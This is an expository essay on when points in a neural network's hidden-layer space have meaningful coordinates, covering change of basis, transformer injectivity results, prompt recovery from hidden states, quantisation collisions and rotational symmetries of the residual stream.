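# When a point in a neural network's representation space has a unique coordinate description

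## What it means to give a point in a hidden layer coordinates

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The function runs in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes another list from it. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. The list that a layer computes for a given input is that input's representation, or hidden state, at that layer.

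Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. A list of several thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same algebra works there. A layer's representation space is the vector space that contains all its representations.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, often study these points. They measure which points lie close together, look for a direction that tracks whether a sentence is in French, or watch a single number to see what makes it rise. The same point has different coordinates on different axes. Much of this work uses the axes in the model's file without questioning them, though it is often unclear why those should be the right ones.

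### From text or an image to a vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their layout. First, a table assigns each token a vector, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a series of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer moves information between token positions, so the vector at the word "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The other layer, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

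No layer replaces the vector it receives. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get its own input ("reading"), computes something, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product back ("writing"). The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. After two blocks it equals

embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂,

a plain sum of the embedding and of every layer's output so far. Elhage and colleagues put its size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless another layer cancels it. Space is short all the same, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

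An image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small weighted sums across the grid, layer after layer, until it has one vector for the whole image. A final matrix turns that vector into a score for each possible label.

*Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) treats each neuron of a layer as one axis of the layer's space, so neuron i corresponds to the vector with a 1 in the i-th place and 0 everywhere else. If every neuron stood for its own concept, we could interpret a vector by reading its entries one at a time. Some neurons do seem to behave this way, but many do not. Bau reports that neuroscientists mostly hold the distributed view, in which every neuron takes part in encoding many concepts. On this view, a concept corresponds to some direction in the space, and there is no obvious reason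 for that direction to line up with a neuron's axis.

### One point, many lists

A basis, or set of axes, is a set of independent directions whose weighted sums reach every point of the space. Independent means that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The multipliers in the sum are the point's coordinates, and each point has exactly one list of them. If two different lists gave the same point, subtracting one sum from the other would give zero with at least one nonzero multiplier. The direction with that multiplier would then be a weighted sum of the others, which contradicts independence.

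Take the point (3, 1) in the plane, three units to the right and one up. Leave the point where it is and turn both axes by 45 degrees anticlockwise. The new axes run along (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives each a length of 1. The coordinate on each new axis comes from multiplying matching entries and adding:

(3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/√2 = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83

(3 × (−1) + 1 × 1)/√2 = −2/√2 ≈ −1.41

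So the same point now has the coordinates (2.83, −1.41). Its length is still √10, about 3.16, because the squares of the old coordinates add up to 9 + 1 = 10 and those of the new ones to 8 + 2 = 10. This change of coordinates is a rotation, and rotations preserve all lengths and angles.

Other changes of basis do not preserve the length calculated from the coordinates. If the horizontal axis stays at (1, 0) and the other tilts to (1, 1), the point is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), so its coordinates are (2, 1). The usual length formula then gives √5, about 2.24. Both conversions are invertible linear maps, so one matrix turns the old coordinates into the new ones and another turns them back.

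Something different happens with three directions in the plane. Take (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For any number c at all,

(3, 1) = (3 − c) × (1, 0) + (1 − c) × (0, 1) + c × (1, 1).

The list is (3, 1, 0) when c = 0, (2, 0, 1) when c = 1, and (−7, −9, 10) when c = 10. Each point has infinitely many lists whenever the directions reach every point and outnumber the dimensions. Researchers who use these larger sets of directions, called dictionaries, therefore need a further rule to choose one list.

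### Three questions about uniqueness

Someone who asks whether a representation is unique may have any of three things in mind, and they are easy to confuse.

A point determines its input if the map from inputs to points is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same point. Two inputs that share a point form a collision. Bau recalls an example from the 1987 literature on distributed representations, in which one group of neurons encodes the horizontal positions of dots and another group encodes their vertical positions. Two dots at (1, 2) and (3, 4) activate the neurons for 1 and 3 in the first group and those for 2 and 4 in the second. Two dots at (1, 4) and (3, 2) activate exactly the same neurons. No choice of axes can distinguish the two pairs, because both are represented by the same point. Collisions appear to be much less of a problem in language models.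 *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a proof that in standard decoder-only transformers, for essentially all settings of the weights, different prompts yield different vectors at the last token.

*Do the model and its training determine the axes?* That depends on whether the architecture, the weights or the training data single out some directions over others. The result about prompts doesn't help here, because an injective model stays injective when its whole representation space is rotated. Usually, a representation is identifiable only up to a class of changes, meaning that the evidence fixes it except for changes in that class. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), for instance, starts from theory according to which networks trained for classification recover the underlying features of their data up to a linear transformation. Such a result rules out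 curved coordinates but still allows any basis.

A chosen set of directions determines a point's coefficients if the set is a basis, but not if it is larger than a basis, as the three directions in the plane showed. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes h = Fa, where h is the representation, the columns of F are feature directions and the entries of a are the strengths of each feature's activation. If F has more columns than h has entries, h and F do not determine a. *From superposition to sparse codes* handles this in a separate step with sparse coding, which searches for a vector a with few non-zero entries.

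### What is definite and what is in doubt

A given model's stored numbers are fixed, so if it runs twice on the same sentence, the seventh number at the twelfth layer will be the same both times, apart from rounding differences. It is unclear whether the seventh axis has anything to do with how the computation works.

The example in the plane shows why. Suppose the next layer computes twice the first coordinate minus the second, which gives 5 for (3, 1). If we store the rotated coordinates (2.83, −1.41) instead and change the next layer's weights from (2, −1) to (0.71, −2.12), the layer computes 0.71 × 2.83 + 2.12 × 1.41, which is again 5. The two versions also agree at every other point.

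Cain gives the general rule that multiplying the representation h by any invertible matrix D and replacing the next layer's matrix W with WD⁻¹ leaves the product Wh unchanged. ("Gauge", in Cain's title, is the physicist's word for a choice of coordinates that affects no outcome.) Cain made such a change to a small trained network that recognises handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, and the scores behind the predictions moved by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error. Elhage and colleagues similarly observe that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

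The two files therefore contain different numbers, but the networks they store compute the same function. Anyone who assigns a meaning to coordinate seven needs a reason to prefer one file to the other. There may be such a reason. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the stored axes of a trained transformer stand out from other directions, which makes them a privileged basis.

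### Should interpretability do without coordinates?

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed a strict standard under which interpretability tools should not depend on the coordinate system at all. If a network's successive states are x₁, x₂ and so on, with xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ), then any state xᵢ can be replaced by g(xᵢ), where g is any reversible transformation. The network still computes the same thing if the step before xᵢ ends by applying g and the step after it begins by undoing g. A tool meets the standard if it assigns the same meaning to the same structure in both versions of the network. Besides changes of basis, g can be a nonlinear transformation such as the switch to polar coordinates, which turns (3, 1) into a length of 3.16 and an angle of about 18 degrees.

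Few properties survive that much freedom, but a bottleneck does. Suppose a layer maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers, but all its outputs depend on just 22 summary numbers. 22 numbers still suffice however one relabels the inputs and outputs. Wentworth would look for this bottleneck in the Jacobian, the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Its rank, the number of independent directions in it, is at most 22 at every point. Near any single point, only the rank survives, because a suitable choice of coordinates turns the Jacobian into any other matrix of the same size and rank. Over the whole space, topology survives as well, such as whether the inputs that lead to a given output form one loop, two loops or a knot.

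Wentworth did not think this was enough. He guessed that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of interpretability and topology a small part of the rest. The worst loss is sparsity. With unlimited freedom to choose coordinates, one can always find some in which the layers look sparse, so finding sparsity would give no information about the network. He therefore looked for a way to restrict the permitted transformations. He thought the most promising restriction was to exclude coordinate systems that change drastically when the weights change slightly.

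In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, the machine-learning researcher Suraj Srinivas is more pessimistic about existing models. He argues that features are arbitrary because training scores a model on its outputs, while interpreters examine its internals, and many different internals produce the same outputs. An invertible transformation can even make a representation unintelligible without changing the model's behaviour. Srinivas sees the same problem in gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, because two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. He acknowledges that some architectures favour the neuron axes and that high-level concepts tend to be linear functions of the representation, but he regards both as accidental structure and a poor foundation. He proposes changing training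 through smoothness penalties or architectural constraints that leave less room for equivalent internals, but he leaves open which constraints would do this for features.

The argument establishes that every model has counterparts that give the same answers with scrambled hidden representations, but not that training is as likely to produce one of these as a readable model. Experiments can measure that likelihood. The next layer's matrix can absorb a linear change, but a complicated non-linear one generally requires an extra component to undo it, which arguably makes the result a different computation with the same answers. The freedom that matters in practice is therefore probably much narrower than "any invertible transformation". It may be even narrower than Cain's rule allows. Cain tested that rule at a single hidden layer of small models and warned that residual pathways and normalization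 layers in large transformers may add further structure.

Chris Olah's emphasis in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's. He compares a representation to the memory of a running program. Nobody can understand a program by going through all its inputs, because their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Reverse engineers instead divide the memory into variables and learn what each one stands for, and Olah thinks networks require the same treatment. He also objects to counting any function of the input as a feature, since a mixed "car and cat detector" would then be as good as a car detector. A tool that ignored all coordinates could not distinguish the two, because "car" and "cat" span the same plane as "car plus cat" and "car minus cat".

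I would not read these positions as flatly incompatible.

Olah's account requires axes, and Wentworth's standard requires only that something other than the order of numbers in a file determine them. In the example in the plane, moving a point along (1, 2) leaves the next layer's result unchanged, since 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The same line has this property in a rotated copy of the model, so the direction is a feature of the computation regardless of the coordinates used.

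### The order of the checks

Someone who wants to interpret a representation should first check for collisions, where two inputs map to the same point, because no analysis of that point can tell them apart. The next step is to identify the model's symmetries, which are changes to the weights that alter the hidden coordinates but leave the output the same for every input. A finding that a symmetry would overturn depends on the particular coordinates stored in the model file. Theory may show that training further restricts the choice of coordinates, and tests of the stored axes show whether they are special in practice.

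Once the interpreter knows how much freedom remains, they can choose a measure of similarity that does not depend on it, and they have some basis for reading or changing a single direction. Splitting the point into a larger set of features reopens the question about coefficients, and features that lie on curves need coordinates that a single straight axis cannot supply. Comparing models is best left until last because it involves all these difficulties and one more. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) points out that independently trained networks have no common numbering of neurons, so the seventh neuron of one has no particular connection to the seventh neuron of another.

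## Checking whether different inputs reach the same point

Several operations inside a transformer discard information, which is a reason to expect collisions to be common. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before a layer processes it, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The result for (10, 20, 30) is also the same, apart from the effect of a tiny correction that prevents division by zero. Attention computes weighted averages of the vectors at different positions, and many collections of vectors have the same average.

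*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where averaging does produce an exact collision. Suppose a transformer has no information about token positions and every token can attend to every other. The prompts "10" and "1100" then have the same last-token state whatever the weights are, because the averages depend only on the ratio of ones to zeros.

The usual decoder-only language models have position information, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Their set of possible inputs is also finite, since a prompt is a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This matters because an operation that merges many points can still keep the points in a finite set separate. For example, a lamp projects all the points along each ray onto one spot on the wall, but ten beads scattered around a room almost always cast ten separate shadows.

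### Why almost every setting of the weights separates all prompts

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, by Giorgos Nikolaou, Tommaso Mencattini and colleagues, proves something similar for transformers. Take two different prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last-token state of s at the final layer when the weights are θ. The squared distance between the two states is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

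The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. The proof keeps the prompts fixed and asks for which weights this happens.

The function h is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Matrix products, the exponentials in attention, the square root in normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU all have this property, and combining them preserves it. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, suppose a toy model with weights u and v gives one prompt the state u² and another the state uv. The states agree when u(u − v) = 0, which describes two lines in the plane of possible weights. Lines have no area, so a random draw from a spread-out distribution has probability zero of landing on them.

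We still need to show that h is not zero everywhere, and it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, we can make every layer contribute nothing, so that the last state is the last token's embedding plus its position vector. If they differ earlier, we can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copies information about the token there. In the position-free transformer, the distance between the prompts "10" and "1100" is zero for all weights, so no such setting exists.

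This argument covers one pair of prompts. A finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length allow only finitely many pairs, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume. Random starting weights therefore map every prompt to a different point with probability one.

Training could in principle undo this by moving the weights into the collision set. For a single weight θ with loss θ²/2, the gradient is θ, so a gradient step of size η replaces θ with (1 − η)θ. With η = 0.1, the step shrinks every interval of starting values by a tenth. With η = 1, it sends every starting value to 0, and if 0 were a collision weight, training would always end in a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient steps on a transformer do not collapse the space of weights like this. The factor by which a step changes small volumes is a real-analytic function of the weights, and it is nonzero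 for at least one setting of the weights, so it is nonzero for almost all settings. A spread-out distribution of weights therefore stays spread out after any finite number of steps, regardless of the choice of training batches.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer. At each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all weights, or almost every setting of the weights separates all prompts.

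### Assumptions and engineered exceptions

The theorem requires smooth components, starting weights drawn from a distribution with a density, and finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Outside these conditions, one can build collisions by hand. If two tokens have the same embedding, replacing one with the other in a prompt produces a collision. If two positions have the same position vector and the other weights suppress all further position signals, prompts that differ only at those positions can also collide. Nikolaou and colleagues consider these cases deliberate constructions. The first could also happen by accident, for instance when a developer adds a token to the vocabulary and copies its starting vector from an existing token.

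von Strauss shows that the result also holds for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, provided that its updates do not flatten the space of weights. His analysis leaves out weight and gradient clipping, low-precision training and, formally, the ReLU activation function, which has a kink at zero. Developers of large models routinely use clipping and 16-bit arithmetic. Worse, all the weights a computer can store form a finite grid, which has no volume itself, so "probability zero" loses its force there. The theorem is a good reason to expect few collisions in a real model, but only tests can show how far apart the states are.

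### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found no collisions in any model at any layer. The smallest distances were as follows:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
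|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B, 4-bit weights) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances grow with depth, but in Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found that the vectors also get longer from layer to layer. When he divided the distances by a typical vector length for each layer, the separation stayed roughly level, so the larger distances don't mean that later layers are safer.

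A random sample of texts contains few long, nearly identical prompts, which are the hardest cases. For a harsher test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. They report comparing over 343 billion pairs per model, but that number appears to fit only Gemma, whose vocabulary yields about 34 billion pairs of tokens for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens yields roughly 13 billion pairs across all ten prompts. Even the larger search is exhaustive only for the final token after those ten prompts.

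### Recovering a prompt from its states

If every prompt has its own point, we should be able to recover the prompt from that point. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the states at all token positions of one layer.

The state at the first position depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state, and keeps that token. The state at the second position depends only on the first two tokens, and the first is now known, so the same search finds the second. Each position takes at most one pass through the vocabulary. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is at most about a million checks. Gradients help the algorithm try likely candidates first.

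In the main test, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small. Ninety were meaningful sentences and ten were random token sequences. Recovery took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when the algorithm tried candidates in random order. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 prompts of ten tokens and also recovered every one.

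This is a weaker result than inverting the theorem's map, which concerns only the last token's state. Someone with only that state would face about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts and could not confirm the first token before guessing the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

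Quantisation saves memory and time by storing a network's weights or activations with fewer bits. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, but its states can still take finely spaced values. Rounding the activations restricts the states to a coarse grid, so two nearby points may become identical.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested rounded weights and found no collisions. They also say that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance between states, but their last-layer figures do not support this in every case.

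| Model | Full precision | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 (5.2 times) | 2.281 (1.8 times) |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 (2.4 times) | 1.748 (1.5 times) |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 (2.4 times) | 18.368 (2.1 times) |

The full-precision column also differs from the last-layer distances in the earlier table, where Llama has 0.620 and Mistral has 1.274. The value 1.274 appears under a different model in each table, which suggests an error in one of them. With the earlier figures, the 4-bit ratio would be 3.7 for Llama and 1.4 for Mistral, so the claim fails for Mistral with either set of figures. A larger distance would not mean much if rounding had also made the vectors longer.

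von Strauss tested rounded activations, using 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages. He found no collisions in the unrounded states, which his software computed in a 16-bit format, and none after rounding them to 8 bits. At 4 bits he did find a small number, mostly in deeper layers.

He also gives a condition under which rounding is safe. If m is the smallest distance between any two states in the set, no collision can occur when every state moves by less than m/2. Rounding each of d coordinates to the nearest multiple of a step δ moves a state by at most √d × δ/2, so any step below m/√d is safe. For a state of 4,096 numbers, where √d is 64, this guarantee requires a step below about 0.0097 with Llama's last-layer distance of 0.620, and below about 0.000016 with its first-layer distance of 0.001. Larger steps will often do no harm, because rounding errors seldom combine in the worst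 way, but they are not guaranteed to avoid collisions.

### The counting limit

For long enough prompts, collisions must exist on any real computer. Take a last-token state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which are the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. The state has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits and can therefore take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Choosing one token out of 128,256 takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. Dividing gives

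65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,862 tokens.

There are about 16,000 times as many prompts of 3,863 tokens as there are possible states, so some of these prompts must produce the same state. Current models accept prompts many times as long. Using 32 bits per number would only double the maximum length at which every prompt could have its own state, to about 7,724 tokens.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns exact real numbers. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single coordinate could take a different value for every possible prompt. The theorem guarantees that the distance between two states is greater than zero, but that distance may be smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers in the computer's format.

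The count does not show which prompts collide. Nearly all the prompts it covers are strings of random tokens, and collisions between two readable texts may be much rarer. It also does not apply to SIPIT, which gets another 65,536 bits of state with every 17-bit token. Nor can it explain the collisions at 4 bits, which came from states that were already close together. At 4 bits, a state of this width has 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible values, and there were only 100,000 prompts.

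### Near-collisions in repetitive prompts

A year before the injectivity proof, Barbero and colleagues showed how the states of different prompts can come to lie so close together, an effect they call representational collapse. Suppose a prompt consists of a 0 followed by n ones, and an attention head weights all tokens equally. If each token contributes its own numerical value, the average is n/(n + 1). Adding another 1 raises it to (n + 1)/(n + 2), an increase of 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). For n = 20, the two averages are about 0.9524 and 0.9545. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, which has steps of 1/256 in this range, both round to 0.953125.

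Barbero and colleagues prove that, in a whole transformer, repeating a sequence's last token once more changes the last-token state by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. The proof assumes that position information fades to nothing with distance. In Gemma 7B, the final-layer states for n ones and n + 1 ones differed by little more than rounding error when n was about 50. Varying the digits delayed this convergence, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Barbero and colleagues link the effect to mistakes in copying and counting. For example, when they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last element of a row of digits that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits.

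These results fit the later theorem, because a distance can be positive at every length and still shrink towards zero. They also fit the later tests, which mostly used ordinary text. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the minimum distance rises over the first few tokens and then levels off. For the worst-separated pairs, von Strauss found that the distance between states per differing token fell as prompts got longer.

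Results for the average prompt are therefore weak evidence about the difficult ones, and someone checking a particular model should include the inputs that their claim depends on. For a claim about how a model counts, those are repetitive prompts that differ by one item. The distances also need a baseline, such as how much a state changes when the same prompt runs in a different batch. If a distance is exactly zero, the tokens should be checked first, because two long texts can become the same input when the software cuts them to a maximum length. Von Strauss removed such duplicates before he compared any states.

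### Collisions that arise before the model

The theorem starts from tokens, but some different inputs become identical before they reach the network. For example, a tokenizer that converts text to lower case gives "US" and "us" the same tokens. This can happen more easily with images, because most software first shrinks them to a standard size.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, constructed pairs of visibly different images that become identical after resizing. The simplest way to halve an image's width is to average neighbouring pixels, which turns both (100, 100) and (120, 80) into 100. Common software uses more elaborate weighted sums, but these also reduce some patterns to zero. When the widely used bicubic method halves the width, one such pattern changes four neighbouring columns by 1, −3, 3 and −1. Any multiple of it also works, so the pattern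 can be made strong enough to see. One pair shows a mathematics problem with three marks in one version and two in the other, so the correct counts differ, but the model receives the same numbers bit for bit.

They produced such pairs for three vision-language models, and all 45 attempts succeeded. None of 147 control pairs, which lacked the exact pattern, became identical. The difference in the models' decision scores was exactly zero for the 18 pairs on which they could compare them. Their method works for 17 of the 20 bicubic resizing set-ups they examined, and they proved that it cannot work for the other three, which shrink images by a factor that is not a whole number.

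Nobody knows how often this happens to ordinary photographs. The pairs are artificial, and the size of a natural image is rarely a whole-number multiple of the target size. Even among 200 benchmark images that Cakiroglu and colleagues had first resized to suit the method, only 48 gave an identical pair, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. Such collisions are easy to check for by comparing the preprocessed inputs.

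### Invariance by design

Developers sometimes want different inputs to reach nearly the same point. For example, a classifier for satellite images should probably ignore which way up a picture is. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR and DINO train a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image, like two different crops.

Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, added such an invariance to DINO, an already trained model. They left its weights unchanged and trained a small network on its output, so that rotated copies of an image ended up close together while the distances between the vectors of unrotated images barely changed. A linear classifier labelled 71% of rotated test images correctly on the original vectors and 94% with the extra network. A similar network for noisy images raised accuracy from 58% to 86%.

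The invariance is approximate, so these are not exact collisions. The small remaining differences may still carry some information about the rotation, but an interpreter looking for the angle may well find nothing usable. The training is meant to remove this information, so that failure would not be a fault in the probe.

### What a unique point leaves open

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their result that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is right for exact states but too strong for stored ones. Even for exact states, their result doesn't show how hard the information is to extract.

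The other half of Słowikowski and Majewski's study shows that a search can miss the right input even when that input is unique. Besides running SIPIT, they built their own search, which adjusts a continuous vector until the model's state matches the target and then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more steps and a wider choice of candidates. Most of the errors involved very common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings are close together. The errors were easy to detect because a wrong token did not reproduce the observed state.

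Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, found a larger gap in models of DNA, where researchers often average the states at all positions into one vector. Among 2,000 sampled sequences of 100 letters, no two had the same vector. A sequence of that length carries only 200 bits, which the vectors also had room for. Yet the decoder they trained did much worse on long sequences than on short ones. For one model, the similarity between the reconstruction and the original fell from 0.98 at 10 letters to 0.68 at 100, where 1 means identical. Kreuer and colleagues caution that finding no collisions in a sample doesn't prove injectivity or show that anyone can decode the vectors in practice.

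Injectivity also doesn't establish what the points mean. Two prompts with different points may still lead to the same answer. More importantly, the theorem already holds for random starting weights, so an untrained network gives almost every prompt its own point even though the axes of its space don't represent anything.

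## Finding the changes of axes that leave the model's output unchanged

Even if a model maps every prompt to a different point, the coordinates of those points may be arbitrary. How arbitrary they are depends on which matrices can multiply a hidden vector without changing the output when the surrounding weights are adjusted to compensate.

Under Cain's rule from the first section, the next layer's matrix W can absorb any invertible change D of the hidden vector h. The rule works because D⁻¹ undoes D:

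(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = W(D⁻¹D)h = Wh.

The matrix D = diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If the model's next step adds the two coordinates, its weights are W = (1, 1), and h = (3, 1) gives 3 + 1 = 4. In the new coordinates, the vector is Dh = (6, 1) and the weights are WD⁻¹ = (0.5, 1), so the output is still 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 1 = 4. Someone who judged a coordinate's importance by the size of its weight would rank the two coordinates equally before the change of axes, but would rank the second higher after it.

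### New weights or an extra matrix

If the previous layer computes h = W₁x + b₁, we can make it produce the vector Dh in the equation by replacing W₁ with DW₁ and b₁ with Db₁. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives this as the simplest case, and it works for every invertible D. The network then computes the same output with different weights, so the change is a symmetry.

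Most hidden layers also apply a nonlinear function to each entry, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let h = ReLU(W₁x), and let D be the rotation from the first section that turned (3, 1) into (2.83, −1.41). ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no choice of W₁ makes the layer produce that vector. We can still multiply by D after the ReLU and replace W with WD⁻¹ to undo the rotation, but this adds a matrix that the original architecture doesn't have. I'll call this kind of change a re-description.

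Discussions of arbitrary coordinates often conflate the two, and Cain's rule covers both. The difference matters because a re-description exists for every layer of every network and every invertible D, so we learn nothing about a particular network from the fact that one exists. When a change of axes requires an extra matrix, some step of the architecture, such as the ReLU in a ReLU layer, treats the stored axes differently from other axes.

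Zhao and colleagues show that D is a symmetry if σ(Dz) = D′σ(z) for every vector z and some invertible matrix D′, where σ is the nonlinear function. The layer before then absorbs D, and the layer after absorbs the inverse of D′. The matrix diag(2, 1) from the example above meets this condition for ReLU, because doubling a number before or after the ReLU gives the same result. It is therefore a true symmetry of a ReLU layer, while the 45-degree rotation is only a re-description. Finding the symmetries of a transformer means checking which matrices meet this condition at each of its nonlinear steps.

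### The residual stream

Layers add their outputs to the residual stream without any nonlinear function acting on the sum. The only nonlinear step between the stream and the layers that read it is a normalisation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, up to a constant factor, and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, show that rotations pass through the division. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or a mirror image of one ("rotation" will cover both). Q preserves lengths, so

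RMSNorm(Qx) = Qx/‖Qx‖ = Q(x/‖x‖) = Q RMSNorm(x).

When normalisation includes gains, rotating before it and rotating after it can give different results. Take x = (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Gains of 2 and 1 turn that into (1.2, 0.8), and a quarter turn anticlockwise then gives (−0.8, 1.2). If the quarter turn comes first, x becomes (−4, 3), which normalises to (−0.8, 0.6), and the gains give (−1.6, 0.6). Folding the gains into the next matrix fixes this. Multiplying each column of that matrix by the matching gain and setting all the gains to 1 leaves the output unchanged, and the remaining normalisation treats all directions alike.

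Ashkboos and colleagues then list what has to rotate together:

- Q multiplies every token's embedding, and any position vector that the model adds to the stream.
- Q multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream, from the left, along with the bias that the layer adds to its output.
- Qᵀ, the transpose of Q and also its inverse, multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream, from the right. This includes the unembedding.

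When a layer receives Qx instead of x from the stream, the normalisation outputs Q RMSNorm(x). The reading matrix cancels Q, so every number inside the layer is unchanged. The writing matrix turns the layer's output y into Qy, and the stream becomes Qx + Qy = Q(x + y). The same happens at each later layer, and the unembedding then cancels Q, so the model's output is unchanged.

All layers must share one rotation, because the stream adds up their outputs and a sum of differently rotated vectors would be meaningless. Specifying that rotation in a 4,096-dimensional space still takes 4,096 × 4,095/2 numbers, about 8.4 million, and none of them affects the output. The architecture therefore gives no reason to interpret the stream's stored axes individually. If those axes stand out in a trained model, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found, training must treat them differently from other directions.

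Unlike a rotation, a stretch applied before normalisation generally can't be undone afterwards. For example, D = diag(2, 1) turns (3, 4) into (6, 4), which normalises to (0.83, 0.55). Undoing D gives (0.42, 0.55), about 31% shorter than the correct (0.6, 0.8). For the vector (0, 5), there is no error. Because the error depends on the input, no fixed matrix can correct it. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for merging neurons, avoids this problem by splitting a general invertible matrix into a rotation and a triangular matrix. It passes only the rotation through the normalisation and merges the triangular matrix into the weights that follow.

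Doubling every value in the stream barely changes the model's output, because the normalisation divides the factor out. The overall scale of the stream therefore carries little information. The cancellation is not exact, because software adds a tiny constant before dividing.

LayerNorm, the older normalisation, subtracts the mean, which removes the part of the vector that lies along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the all-ones direction different from the rest. For example, subtracting the mean from (3, 1) leaves (1, −1), which is (0, −1.41) in the axes turned by 45 degrees. But if LayerNorm receives the same point in the turned coordinates, (2.83, −1.41), it subtracts their mean of 0.71 and leaves (2.12, −2.12), which is a different result from (0, −1.41).

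A rotation is a symmetry of an unmodified LayerNorm model only if it keeps the all-ones line in place. Ashkboos and colleagues make the other rotations symmetries too by moving the mean subtraction into the embedding and into every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The stream's entries then always average zero, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm. The converted network has a slightly different architecture but computes the same function.

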